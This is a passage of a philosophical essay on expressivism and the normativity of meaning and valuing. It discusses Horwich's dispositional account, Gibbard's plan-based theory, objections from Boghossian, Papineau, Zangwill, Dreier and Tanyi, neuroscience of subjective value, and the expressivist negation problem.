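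The problem is worse for valuing. Suppose Ruth's parents praised her whenever they saw her being honest. This could have made her value honesty, seeming honest, or honesty towards people who might find her out. Her parents would have praised the same behaviour in all three cases. Evolutionary history is no more helpful, since honesty probably benefited our ancestors by giving them a good reputation, which is not what an honest person values. But how Ruth behaves now depends on which of these she values. If she values honesty itself, she will tend to own up to mistakes that nobody could discover. This suggests that a naturalist should look at a state's present role as well as its history.

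### The tendency that explains the rest

Paul Horwich has developed an account of this kind for the meanings of words and defends it in the 2022 collection of essays on Gibbard. He holds that a word means what it does because people tend to use it in a certain way. For example, people tend to accept "that's red" in response to red light, and to accept "not p" if and only if they reject "p". He suggests that people tend to accept "I ought to do it" only when they feel some inclination to do it, which should please an expressivist.

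Anil Gupta showed that not every tendency to accept sentences containing a word determines what the word means. Suppose someone introduces the word "tanr" to mean "true and not red". Since no proposition is red, people who learn the word will accept that the proposition that snow is white is tanr if and only if snow is white. They accept the same thing about "true", yet the two words differ in meaning. Horwich's solution is that the tendency must be basic, which means that it explains the rest of the word's use. The tendency to accept such sentences is basic for "true", but for "tanr" the basic tendency is to accept the definition, which also explains why people accept "nothing tanr is red".

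This helps with Kripke's problem about "plus" by removing the critics' assumption that a naturalist must find a disposition to give the right answer to every sum. Nobody has such a disposition. Horwich replies that the basic tendency only has to explain how a speaker uses the word. For "plus", it might be a tendency to accept the rules for carrying digits. Together with the speaker's limited attention, that would explain both her right answers and her slips on fifteen-digit sums. If this tendency gives "plus" its ordinary meaning, then she means addition by the word, and her slips are mistakes.

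We can treat Ruth's lies when she is tired and embarrassed in the same way. One explanation is that she has a tendency towards honesty, which tiredness and embarrassment disrupt. Another is that she has a tendency towards honesty-except-when-tired-and-embarrassed, which nothing disrupts. Both explanations predict the same lies. Horwich argues that scientists outside physics choose between such pairs of explanations all the time, by asking which is simpler and which fits better with what they already know. Tiredness and embarrassment probably disrupt much else that Ruth does. They make her forget appointments and snap at her children, and nobody would infer that she values punctuality-except-when-tired. The first explanation is therefore better, and neither it nor the reason for preferring it includes a claim about what Ruth ought to do.

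Horwich also adds rule-following to the bare tendency. He thinks people who mean something by a word follow a rule they have not put into words. To follow such a rule, a person has to conform to a regularity and sometimes show dissatisfaction with what she has just done, or correct it. He takes this idea from Wittgenstein, who noted that someone watching a strange game can often tell a mistake from a correct move by the players' reactions. Ruth's unease after a lie would be such a reaction. It does not have to follow every lie, and her unease about keeping a friend's secret need not count against the account if something else explains it, such as worry about the friend.

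### Whether norms could explain what people say

Gibbard agrees with Horwich that a speaker's basic tendencies determine what she means, but he thinks they do so by determining how she ought to use her words. Because people have a certain basic tendency with the word "or", they ought to use it in a certain way, and its meaning consists in this obligation.

Horwich objects that meanings have to explain what people say. Rosa says "it's raining" partly because of what she means by those words, but how she ought to use them seems unable to explain what she actually does. Gibbard can reply that her obligation consists in her tendency to use the words in certain ways, so whatever the tendency explains, the obligation explains too. Similarly, if people can see through a liquid because it is water, it is equally correct to say that they can see through it because it is H2O.

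But we have a strong reason to think that water is H2O, and Horwich doubts that we have any comparable reason to think that obligations consist in tendencies. Physicists concluded that the temperature of a gas consists in the energy of its molecules because that energy explains what hot gases do. Nobody argues this way that killing is wrong. Horwich concludes that Gibbard makes his assumption only to save the theory. That may be too harsh, since Gibbard has general reasons for thinking that normative words pick out natural properties. Still, if the tendency explains everything Rosa says, it is hard to see what the obligation adds to the explanation.

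Gibbard also argues that natural descriptions leave meanings less definite than they really are. In logic, for example, different sets of axioms can yield exactly the same theorems. If a speaker accepts all the theorems, it may be indeterminate which of her tendencies are basic, and therefore what she means by "and". That would be absurd, because the French "et" definitely means "and".

Horwich answers that a speaker's psychology can settle which principles are basic, even if logic does not. She finds some principles immediately obvious and works out others from them, and psychologists could in theory discover which are which. He adds that Gibbard's own account has more trouble identifying the basic principles. A speaker arguably ought to accept every logical truth simply because it is true, so her obligations do not single out any of them as basic. Horwich is right about this, although his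 answer relies on psychological findings we don't yet have, and real speakers may differ in what they find obvious.

In *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, Baker challenges Gibbard's main reason for bringing in an "ought", which is the case of the two philosophers who agree on everything about a speaker except what she means. Baker replies, much as a naturalist could about the two biologists, that such disagreements often have nothing to do with norms. People can know all about the Pope and still disagree about whether he is a bachelor. Baker thinks Hare's story of the missionary and the cannibal is a better test. We translate the cannibal's word as "good" although he applies it to different things, but if he applied "red" to everything green, we would translate it as "green". Baker argues that "means" does not behave like "good" in such tests, and concludes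 that there is no evidence here that it is normative.

### Correctness without obligation

Meaning does seem to be connected to norms in some way. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to grass and incorrect to apply it to snow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* calls the attempt to show from this that meaning is normative "the simple argument", and describes it as a main focus of recent debate.

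Boghossian accepts that meaning sets a standard of correctness but denies that this standard prescribes what anyone ought to do. A person who means addition by "+" would be correct to say that 68 + 57 is 125, but if she wants to mislead her audience, she ought to say something else. Scores and dance steps also set standards of correctness, as Gideon Rosen has pointed out. Boghossian thinks that such standards are normative in a weak sense, because we can use them to evaluate what people do, but that they do not prescribe anything. The same distinction applies to beliefs. If all the evidence points to the wrong suspect, a detective ought to believe that he is guilty, even though that belief is incorrect.

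Gibbard tried to avoid this objection by considering belief instead of speech. Liars have reasons to say false things, but perhaps nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. Boghossian agrees, but thinks the norm comes from the nature of belief and not from what the belief is about. People can also hope or imagine that snow is white, and different norms apply to hoping and imagining, if any do. Gibbard could connect the norm with meaning if believing something always consisted of accepting a sentence. But infants have beliefs before they have language, and adults looking around a room form many beliefs they never put into words.

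If Boghossian is right, any norms on Ruth's valuing honesty come from the kind of state valuing is, not from its object, since she could also fear honesty or be curious about it. This limits how much his view helps the naturalist. He thinks that belief is itself a normative concept, because nobody fully understands what a belief is without understanding that a false one is defective. A critic could likewise argue that valuing is a normative concept.

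The naturalist can answer that "defective" may mean no more here than it does when said of a heart. She can also accept, with the weak version of Zangwill's view, that norms follow from attitudes without being part of them. Horwich explains how a natural fact can have normative consequences. "Torture" has a purely natural definition, and people ought not to torture. It is good to have an umbrella in the rain, but "umbrella" is not a normative word. Similarly, anyone who accepts that we ought to apply "dog" only to dogs will think that Germans ought to apply "Hund" only to dogs, because the words have the same meaning. For Horwich, sameness of meaning is a natural fact, because two words have the same meaning if the same basic tendency explains their use.

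In *What does intentional normativism require?*, Laurier warns against concluding too much from arguments like Boghossian's. He argues that a judgement can essentially involve a normative concept even if it has no normative force. So even if "Ruth values honesty" gives nobody a reason to do anything, it may still involve normative concepts. Laurier's point is fair, but it concerns the concept of valuing, while the naturalist's claim is about the state of valuing.

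### Minds that reason badly

*Resisting normativism in psychology* (Rey 2007) defines normativism as the claim that any adequate theory of states such as thinking and preferring involves considerations of value that natural science does not need. On this view, one has to judge how good or rational someone is to find out whether they think that fish sleep, but not to find out whether fish sleep.

Psychologists often attribute thoughts to people that are not rational. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist. This explanation attributes a definite belief to people without trying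 to make it look reasonable.

Davidson could accept this example, since he only required people to be mostly rational. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, looks for a harder case in mental modules, which are parts of the mind that do specialised work largely on their own. The usual evidence for them is visual illusions. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, apparently because the part of the mind that judges length by sight does not use what she knows. Gibson argues that there could be modules so irrational that an interpreter who looked for rationality could not make sense of them, although a psychologist could still say what they represent. A normativist might reply that a module's states are not really beliefs. That reply protects the theory but makes it less interesting, because the theory would then not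 cover much of what psychologists study.

Papineau raises the same difficulty about animals and very young children, who seem to have beliefs without following any norms of judgement. He thinks normativists have to say either that a dog follows such norms or that it has no beliefs, and he finds both implausible. He also denies that widespread irrationality is hard to reconcile with human achievements such as the moon landing. In his view, people mostly rely on quick methods that were good enough for their ancestors, and use better ones when a question matters to them.

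These cases count against the view that having attitudes requires following norms or being sensitive to them, but not against Zangwill's view, which is only that norms apply to anyone who has attitudes, however badly they reason. It would be odd to call a dog irrational for failing to draw a conclusion it could never draw, but Zangwill could reply that only very simple norms apply to dogs.

### What neuroscientists measure

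If valuing is a natural state, scientists might already be studying it. Neuroscientists often study what they call subjective value, usually by scanning people's brains while they choose between snacks, gambles or sums of money. In a 2013 meta-analysis called *The valuation system*, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined the results of 206 such studies. Part of the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead and part of the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain, were more active the more a person valued an option. These areas responded to money as well as to rewards like food, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

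These findings support the idea that the brain compares very different things on something like a common scale. But the studies mostly measure wanting, because researchers usually infer subjective value from what people choose or how much they will pay. Nora, the reluctant smoker, would pay a lot for a cigarette after a day without one, so by this measure cigarettes have a high subjective value for her.

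Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have shown that even wanting comes in more than one kind. Their 2016 review *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* describes rats that had lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved, but they still licked their lips at the taste of sugar placed in their mouths. In other experiments, researchers made rats eat more, but the rats showed no sign of enjoying the food more. Berridge and Robinson argue that drugs can make the dopamine system oversensitive, so that the sight of a cigarette packet triggers an intense craving even in someone who no longer gets much pleasure from smoking. They distinguish this craving from ordinary desires, which depend on a person's beliefs about what would be good for her or what she would enjoy.

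This result helps the naturalist because it causally explains how Nora can be strongly moved towards something she does not value, where philosophers had relied on everyday examples. But it explains her craving better than it explains her opinion that she should stop.

Molly Crockett and colleagues came closer to studying valuing in a 2017 experiment. They offered people money to give painful electric shocks to either themselves or a stranger. Most people demanded more money to shock the stranger. In those who were most reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain, part of the striatum responded less to money earned that way, and activity in the side of the prefrontal cortex tracked how blameworthy a harmful choice would be. These people may value not hurting others, or they may only dread feeling guilty. To find out, one would have to ask Blackburn's question of whether they would take a pill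 that removed their reluctance. The experiment shows that moral concerns affect the same system as money and food, as one would expect if valuing is a natural state, but it does not yet identify that state.

### Norms as advice about reaching the truth

Even a complete description of how rational people think would not explain why anyone ought to think that way. Papineau agrees, and looks for the explanation outside the theory of what attitudes are. He compares truth to the speed of a car. Speed is a plain physical property, but someone who wants a fast car ought to tune the engine. Likewise, someone who wants true beliefs ought to use methods that tend to produce them, such as logic and careful observation. On this view, norms of judgement are advice for people who care about truth, either because they want it for themselves or because it is morally important.

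Papineau tests this with the example of an elderly man who would be upset to learn how likely he is to get cancer. The man avoids all evidence on the subject and remains cheerful. If norms of judgement were part of belief, there would always be some reason against avoiding the evidence, even if other reasons outweighed it. Papineau sees no such reason if the man can do nothing about the risk. He adds that truth is only one thing people want from their methods. A man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden has wasted his time, even if he ends up with a true and well-supported belief.

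If norms were also part of belief, people would be subject to two sets of norms with nearly the same requirements. One set would apply to anyone who has beliefs, and the other only to those who care about truth. Papineau thinks the second set is enough.

The example of the elderly man is less convincing than it looks, because he controls only which evidence he gets, not what he makes of it. If he instead read his test results, understood that they were bad, and went on believing that he was at low risk, he would seem irrational, however happy the belief made him. Papineau doubts that people can do this deliberately, and says it would be interesting to know why. But most of the norms in the objection concern how a person's attitudes fit together once she has them, not which evidence she gathers, and it is not obvious that they apply only to people who care about truth.

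The order of Papineau's explanation is still useful to an expressivist. He first explains in natural terms what a belief is, then adds that some people value truth, and only then arrives at norms. An expressivist can treat valuing in the same way. She first describes Ruth's valuing honesty by its causes and effects, then treats "don't make that misleading remark" as advice to someone who wants to be honest.

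The advice contains an "ought", however, and Papineau credits John Broome with showing that it is harder to explain than it seems. Suppose Nora wants a cigarette and can get one only by stealing it. It does not follow that she ought to steal it. Broome compares the sentence "if John is married, he must have a wife". The conditional as a whole is necessary, but it is not necessary that John has a wife, since he might have stayed single. Similarly, Nora ought to avoid the combination of wanting the cigarette and not taking the steps needed to get it, which she could do by giving up the desire. Facts about what she wants and how she could get it do not explain why anything is wrong with that combination.

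Papineau leaves this "ought" unexplained because he thinks it is a problem for every philosopher and is not specific to the mind. That is reasonable for someone defending naturalism about belief, but harder for an expressivist to accept, since she set out to explain normative judgements in general. However, the unexplained "ought" now appears in the advice people give about attitudes and no longer in the description of the attitudes themselves. The expressivist can therefore avoid Dreier's circle, because she can say what Ruth's valuing consists in before explaining what people are doing when they call a combination of attitudes irrational.

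## Replying that judgements of rationality also express attitudes

An expressivist who describes valuing by its causes and effects only delays having to explain the word "ought". She could instead grant the critics' claim that nobody can say what Ruth values without implying something about what Ruth ought to think, and then explain this "ought" the same way she explains every other "ought". On this reply, people who call a combination of attitudes irrational express an attitude towards it rather than report a fact about rationality. On Gibbard's 1990 theory they express acceptance of norms that forbid the combination, and on his later theory, a plan to avoid it. If this works, an account of valuing can mention norms of rationality without implying that Platonic facts exist.

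Judgements about feelings are a good test. In an example of Gibbard's, a guest takes the last piece of cake, and her host, who wanted it, feels a flash of resentment. The feeling fades when he reflects that she had as much right to the cake as he did. Gibbard thinks that judging the resentment unwarranted is something like planning not to feel it in such a situation. Connie Rosati, in the 2022 collection of essays on his work, objects that plans are about the future, whereas the host is judging a feeling he already has. Gibbard can answer that contingency plans also cover past situations, such as Caesar's at the Rubicon. Rosati's other objection is harder to answer. The host's reason, that the guest was within her rights, is also a normative judgement, and it does not look like a plan for anything. Gibbard could say that it is one, but the host seems to be thinking about what is wrong with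 his resentment, not about what to feel next time.

The reply can be extended to statements about what someone values. Suppose Ruth can value honesty only if it would be irrational for her to make a remark she believes is misleading. When the anthropologist writes "Ruth values honesty", she attributes to Ruth a state that the anthropologist herself plans not to combine with a decision to mislead a friend. She can have this plan and still think honesty foolish, because in Ruth's place she would avoid the combination by ceasing to value honesty. So she expresses a view about which attitudes go together without endorsing what Ruth values. This differs from avowal expressivism, which *Expression and Meaning* describes as the view that people who say what they feel express that feeling directly, as a moan does, because the anthropologist expresses her own plans while talking about someone else's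 mind.

### Pierre and "chien"

Gibbard worked out this reply mainly for claims about meaning. In his 2009 lecture, he builds the account in four steps.

1. To believe something is to accept a sentence in one's own language that means it. Pierre, who speaks only French, believes that dogs bark by accepting "Les chiens aboient".
2. What a word means, as a particular person uses it, is a matter of which sentences containing it that person ought to accept, and in what circumstances.
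3. To think that someone ought to accept a sentence is to plan to accept it for the case of being that person, with that person's evidence and habits of speech.
4. So to think that Pierre's word "chien" means dog is to have certain plans for the case of being Pierre.

It is not obvious what these plans could be. An English speaker cannot plan to accept the sentence "Dogs bark" if she were Pierre, because Pierre does not speak English. She also cannot just plan to believe, if she were Pierre, that dogs bark. By the first step, that would be a plan to accept whichever French sentence means that dogs bark, and she is still trying to explain what it is for a French sentence to mean this.

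Gibbard's solution uses an idea from Hare. The English speaker can imagine that she is about to become Pierre, who has a dog in plain view. While she still speaks English, she considers the situation she is about to be in and plans to accept "That's a dog" about it. She also plans to accept "Voici un chien" for the case of already being Pierre, with all his habits of speech. The two plans match, except that one has "chien" where the other has "dog". Thinking that "chien" means dog is partly a matter of having plans that match like this across many situations.

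She has good grounds for these plans, since Pierre tends to accept "Voici un chien" when he sees a dog and not when he sees a cat. Gibbard leaves the question of which habits settle what a person's words mean to a separate theory, and he thinks Horwich's may be roughly right. He himself asks what people are claiming when they put forward such a theory.

The account also has to distinguish sentences that Pierre ought to accept because of what they mean from those he ought to accept because of his evidence. Gibbard adapts a device of Rudolf Carnap's, which he illustrates with "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once thought explained burning and rust. Let *T*(phlogiston) be their theory. Replacing the name with a variable gives the claim that something or other behaves as the theory describes, and this claim is false. But people who know that it is false can still understand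 the word, because they accept:

∃*x* *T*(*x*) → *T*(phlogiston)

People who use the word "phlogiston" accept that if anything behaves as the theory describes, phlogiston does, and that if nothing behaves that way, there is no phlogiston. For Gibbard, a word means phlogiston if its user ought to accept both conditionals whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Valuing differs from believing, so Gibbard must extend his account. In his 2022 replies, he proposes to specify other attitudes by their relation to beliefs. For example, to intend to dance is to intend to make the belief "I am about to dance" true. Anyone who ought to believe that she is about to dance ought to believe that she is about to do something, which explains why someone who intends to dance intends to do something. Valuing could get its object in a similar way. This partly answers Boghossian's objection that different norms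 apply to believing and hoping. Boghossian also objected that people have many beliefs they never put into words. Gibbard thinks these beliefs get their content from what they entail, but admits he does not know how to pick them out without already mentioning what they entail.

### Disputes about what someone meant

Gibbard thinks that an account using "ought" can explain disagreements that remain when people agree about everything a speaker is disposed to do. His main example is Pierre as a physicist in 1880, using the French word "masse". In Newton's physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and force is the rate at which momentum changes. So if *m* is mass, *v* velocity and *t* time:

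force = *m* · (d*v*/d*t*) + *v* · (d*m*/d*t*)

Newtonians thought that an object's mass stays the same when its speed changes. The second term is then zero, and force is simply mass times acceleration. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two different quantities have some claim to the name "mass". An object's rest mass, *m*₀, does not depend on its speed. Its relativistic mass does:

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

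Here *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of that speed, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. Momentum is still mass times velocity if "mass" means relativistic mass, but not if it means rest mass.

Philosophers disagree about whether Newtonians meant rest mass or relativistic mass by "mass". Quine thought there was no fact of the matter, and Thomas Kuhn thought Newtonians meant something we cannot express in our terms. All these philosophers could agree about what Pierre said and why. According to Gibbard, they disagree about which sentences to accept if one is Pierre and learns of Einstein's evidence. One option is to keep saying that momentum is mass times velocity and stop saying that mass is constant. Another is to do the reverse.

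Horwich holds that what a Newtonian meant is indeterminate in such cases, and Gibbard treats this as advice not to settle on either option. In his 2022 replies, Gibbard concedes that there are two coherent concepts of meaning, one natural and one normative, and that the natural one, which Horwich uses, has more advantages than he used to believe. But he argues that people ordinarily use the normative one. Suppose that the best causal explanation of how a woman uses "rectangle" is that she has in mind a shape with unequal sides, but that when people imagine being her, they plan to count squares as rectangles because that is simpler. Gibbard expects them to say that her word covers squares, a prediction linguists could test. If he is right, a good explanation of how people use the word "meaning" has to mention their plans, and Horwich's own theory would imply that the word is normative.

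Dreier doubts that such disputes are about anything once both sides have explained themselves. Two people may argue over whether a rook can be promoted to a dragon king, until they discover that one is talking about chess and the other about shogi, a Japanese game that has such a rule. But people who disagree about whether withdrawing life support is murder can understand each other and still disagree. Dreier thinks that disputes about meaning are more like the one about rooks. Suppose that Kurt's habits with "+" fit addition, while everyone around him uses it for Kripke's function quus. Dreier would say that Kurt means plus in one sense of "means" and quus in another, and that nothing further is in dispute. Gibbard replies that Kurt still has to decide whether to accept "68 + 57 = 125" or "68 + 57 = 5".

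The same question arises about Ruth. Two of her friends might agree about when she lies and how she feels afterwards, but one says she values honesty and sometimes lapses, and the other says she values honesty-except-when-tired-and-embarrassed. They probably also disagree about whether she should reproach herself, which supports Gibbard. Dreier could answer that this second disagreement is about how Ruth should treat her lies, not about what she values. If he is right, "Ruth values honesty" is normative only in the way that "this piece is a bishop" is. An anthropologist can describe the rules for bishops without caring about chess, so the expressivist could likewise go back to describing valuing in natural terms.

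### A normative thought about a natural state

Gibbard replies by distinguishing two things people mean by "fact", a true thought and the state of affairs that the thought is about. The thought that Pierre's word "chien" means dog is normative, in Gibbard's view, because having it involves planning. The state of affairs is natural, and presumably consists in Pierre's habits of speech.

He gives a moral example in his 2022 reply to Dreier. Suppose that the right act is always the one with the best prospects for total happiness in the world. Being right and having the best prospects for happiness would then be one property, which people can pick out in two ways. They express a plan when they use the word "right", but not when they talk about happiness. Someone who claims that the two properties are identical also takes a normative position, because the claim amounts to telling people to do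 whatever has the best prospects for happiness.

Ruth's case would work the same way. Her valuing honesty is some natural state she is in, and it can cause her to own up to a mistake. When people describe this state by saying what she values, they use a concept that serves partly to guide thought. Gibbard says that the concept of meaning likewise helps us both to explain why people say what they do and to decide how to deal with what they say. We use talk of values for similar purposes. "She really cares about honesty" can explain why Ruth spoke up, and a friend can also use it to excuse her bluntness or to hold her to a promise.

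This is why Gibbard thinks he has not accepted Platonic facts about rationality. He thinks that normative words are special but, unlike non-naturalists, he thinks that their subject matter is ordinary. He has not said, though, which natural state valuing honesty is. He can say that there is such a state and leave psychologists to find it, but a naturalist who hoped for a description of valuing does not yet have one.

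### Whether the explanation is circular

Dreier (2002), in *The expressivist circle*, part of a journal symposium on Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*, discussed the problem of "invoking norms in the explanation of normative judgment". In the same issue, Blackburn replied to Michael Smith about coherence. According to Tanyi (2017), in *Norm-expressivism and regress*, Blackburn pointed out that a non-cognitivist will not regard a judgement that attitudes cohere as an ordinary belief, because coherence is a substantive standard. An expressivist can say the same about any norm she uses to describe the mind. When she says that two attitudes do not belong together, she too is expressing an attitude.

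But she may seem to have explained nothing. In simplified form, Gibbard's account of "ought" is that one ought not to believe that one ought to do something and yet decide not to do it. He tests this by replacing "ought" with a word nobody knows: one blag not to believe that one blag to do something and yet decide not to do it. A reader learns a little from this. "Blag" probably does not mean "will", for example, since people sometimes believe they will do a thing and then decide against it. But Gibbard admits that the sentence falls far short of explaining the word.

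Dreier does not think this makes the theory viciously circular. In his 2022 chapter, *The Normative Explanation of Normativity*, he points out that Gibbard is explaining what it is to judge that someone ought to do something, not what makes the judgement true.

Dreier also considers whether the expressivist is now pursuing the wrong project. Consequentialists explain what people ought to do by what is good, which is a theory within ethics, whereas expressivists meant to explain ethical thought from outside ethics. He accepts that if claims about meaning are normative, the boundary between these projects is not where philosophers thought it was. Asking what a word means is then partly asking how to use it, so a normative answer should not be surprising. This is reasonable, but it would disappoint expressivists who wanted to explain normative thought in terms that a scientist could use.

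Gibbard applies the theory to itself. He holds that accepting his account of "ought" means adopting a plan for using the word. Someone who has this plan accepts "I ought not to kick that dog" if and only if she also plans not to kick it, whatever else she may be assuming. He uses the same method to explain why Moore's arguments against natural definitions seemed convincing. An egoist might say that by "ought" he just means "would be most gratifying". You can test whether you accept this by imagining that you are about to become him, in a situation where tormenting a chicken would be most gratifying, but you plan not to torment it. If you would then reject his sentence "One ought to torment the chicken", you do not accept what he says about his own meaning.

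If someone asks what it is to adopt Gibbard's plan, Gibbard has to use "ought" again in his answer, and he can answer each further question in the same way. This does not seem to be a vicious regress. Someone who writes a grammar of English in English follows the rules she is describing, and she could go on to analyse her own sentences without showing that she was wrong to begin.

### Norms that justify other norms

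Tanyi's own objection is about justification and is aimed at Gibbard's 1990 theory, on which calling something a reason expresses acceptance of norms. Tanyi argues that people who accept a norm are not only moved by it but also regard it as justified. On his reading, Milgram's obedient subjects were moved by norms that they did not regard as justified. On Gibbard's theory, only further norms can justify a norm. Gibbard describes some higher-order norms about whose judgement to trust, such as that of a calm person who has considered all the relevant facts, and others that give ordinary norms their point. Tanyi asks what justifies these higher-order norms, and argues that an expressivist has no satisfactory answer.

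An expressivist might say that some norms justify themselves. The norm "take the necessary means to your ends" seems to support itself, since following it is part of taking the means to one's ends. But Tanyi cites David Copp's example of a norm requiring people to accept any standard they can express in English in fewer than twenty words. This norm is short enough to support itself in the same way, yet it is plainly absurd. Perhaps norms are justified if they cohere with one another, but a requirement of coherence is another norm, so Tanyi asks what justifies it. Perhaps the chain of justifications is endless and this is not a problem, just as there may be infinitely many theorems of geometry without anyone having proved them all. Tanyi replies that people who want to know whether to act on a norm need a justification they can grasp.

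Expressivists cannot justify every norm without relying on some norm, but realists seem to be in much the same position. If a realist says that a fact about rationality justifies a norm, we can ask how she knows this fact, and her answer will rely on standards of good reasoning. Tanyi sets aside the question of whether such facts would themselves need justification.

The regress is also less of a problem for an account of what valuing is. People can have the tendencies by which Gibbard explains accepting a norm, and can think the norm justified, without having a complete justification for it. Tanyi anticipates part of this answer and says that a theory of normativity must explain what makes norms correct as well as what it is to accept them. An expressivist will reply that what makes norms correct is a normative question. She can answer it by defending particular norms, though like anyone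 else she will eventually reach some that she can only say she finds obvious.

### Whether expressivism can get started

Zangwill argues that expressivism about rationality is impossible. Expressivists about morality explain moral judgements by starting with attitudes that they can describe without moral words, such as a dislike of cruelty. Expressivists about rationality need to start with attitudes that they can describe without normative words. According to Zangwill, there are none, because every attitude essentially has normative properties and we think of attitudes as having them, so expressivism lacks "a non-normative fulcrum". He compares this with attempts to explain talk of causes as a projection of our expectations onto a world without causes. If we cannot conceive of objects without causal powers, we cannot conceive of the world from which that explanation begins. Zangwill concludes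 that anyone who continues to attribute beliefs and desires to people has to be a realist about norms of rationality.

Gibbard can answer that the explanation starts from natural states, however we think of them. Zangwill has trouble ruling this out because, on the weak version of his view, saying that Rosa has a belief is not itself a normative judgement. If so, an expressivist can begin with Rosa's beliefs and plans, even if certain norms always apply to them.

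However, Zangwill thinks that some normative judgements follow logically from descriptions of attitudes. For example, if a man is angry with someone who he does not believe has done anything wrong, Zangwill thinks we can deduce that the man is irrational. An expressivist will probably deny this, because she thinks the conclusion expresses an attitude to such anger, and it is hard to see how a description alone could logically commit anyone to an attitude. Someone might deny that the man is irrational because he thinks a little groundless anger is good for the health. That is an odd opinion, but he need not have misunderstood the description of the man. Zangwill could reply that this person has confused being useful with being rational, but that does not seem to be a mistake in logic.

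An expressivist may also be able to do without a neutral starting point. Suppose she explains Clara's judgement that lying is wrong by saying that Clara has a certain plan. A critic points out that saying what someone plans is normative. The expressivist agrees, and explains that she was expressing her own view about which attitudes to combine in Clara's position. She can add this without withdrawing her first explanation, which was about what Clara is doing when she condemns lying, because the second is about what she herself is doing when she describes Clara. To show that the theory defeats itself, the critic would have to show that a normative description of Clara cannot explain her judgement. People explain one another's conduct with normative descriptions all the time, and Gibbard has argued that this works because normative words pick out natural causes.

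### What still divides the view from non-naturalism

At the end of his 2009 lecture, Gibbard says that a non-naturalist could accept his position. He reads T. M. Scanlon, a prominent non-naturalist, as doing so, and concludes that there is "a way for both camps to arrive at equivalent positions". This is striking because expressivists have usually presented their view as an alternative to non-naturalism.

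The convergence is part of a wider problem, which is that expressivists who accept minimalism are hard to tell from realists. *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson, 2017) discusses a test that Dreier proposed in 2004, which distinguishes the two by what each has to mention to explain normative beliefs. Suppose Michelle believes that sexist slurs are wrong. A realist has to mention wrongness to say what this belief is, but an expressivist can say instead that Michelle plans not to use slurs and to feel guilty if she does. Simpson considers this test "almost correct".

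The test concerns what it is to have a belief, not how someone came to have it. The distinction matters because an expressivist who thinks slurs are wrong could say that Michelle came to believe they are wrong because they are, and because she noticed how they demean people. That sounds like realism, but it does not explain what Michelle's belief consists in.

Gibbard's later theory is a more serious problem for the test, because it brings norms into the expressivist's own explanation. Dreier answers that the explanation contains normative words but no normative facts. He compares these words to "yesterday". If a game took place yesterday, it is a fact that it did, but there is no special kind of day called a yesterday. The word picks out an ordinary day by its relation to the speaker, and someone else could pick out the same day by its date. Similarly, "Michelle plans not to use slurs" may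 pick out an ordinary fact about Michelle in a normative way. Gibbard says that this is his view.

Dreier's answer distinguishes Gibbard from Moore, who thought that goodness was a special property. It is less successful in distinguishing Gibbard from naturalistic realists, many of whom also think that normative words pick out natural facts in their own way. Dreier mentions a suggestion by Billy Dunaway, a co-editor of the 2022 collection, that may help. Dunaway proposes looking at where the norms come into the explanation. An expressivist uses norms about Michelle's thinking to help specify what kind of judgement she has made, because this depends on what she ought to infer from it and what she ought to infer it from. In doing so, the expressivist does not mention the wrongness of slurs, which realists of both kinds need to mention.

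This works well for moral judgements but less well for judgements about rationality. Suppose Michelle thinks that people ought not to have contradictory beliefs. Gibbard explains her thought by saying that she ought not to combine it with a plan to have such beliefs. A Platonist about rationality could accept this explanation and add, without contradicting it, that the norm it uses holds independently of nature. Gibbard does not add this because he thinks natural facts, together with our plans, already account for everything we do when we call attitudes rational or irrational. That is a good reason if it is true, but it depends on a claim about which facts there are, not on the expressivist account of what people are thinking.

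The comparison with "yesterday" also makes the natural facts seem easier to find than they are. Anyone who understands "yesterday" can use a calendar to replace it with a date. There is no agreed method for replacing "ought" with a natural description, and Dreier says only that we could do it if we could be sure which description was right.

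## Explaining why some combinations of values are inconsistent

An expressivist can say that people who call someone irrational are expressing an attitude, but she still has to explain why some attitudes are inconsistent with each other. The simplest case, believing both that murdering is wrong and that it is not wrong, has given expressivists the most trouble. Realists seem to have an easy explanation, because murdering cannot both have and lack the property of being wrong. An expressivist has to find the explanation in the attitudes themselves.

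Geach's point that people can use "wrong" without condemning anything applies here too. In the 1960s he and John Searle argued that "wrong" must mean the same in "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" for the two sentences to be inconsistent, and that expressivists could not allow this. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, describes the reply that expressivists have given since Hare. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but nobody concludes that "green" changes its meaning. Likewise, "wrong" can keep its meaning while the two moral sentences express different attitudes. Expressivists need a rule that determines which attitude the sentence with "not" expresses and explains why it conflicts with the original one.

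### Too few places for "not"

In 1999 Nicholas Unwin pointed out that such a rule is hard to find. A "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong", and each placement makes a different claim about Jon.

| Claim about Jon | Expressivist version |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of murdering. |
| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of murdering. |
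| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not murdering. |

If Jon does not think that murdering is wrong, he may have no opinion. If he thinks that it is not wrong, he considers it permissible. If he thinks that not murdering is wrong, he considers murder a duty. But in "Jon disapproves of murdering", a "not" can go only before "disapproves" or before "murdering", and neither position expresses the view that murder is permissible.

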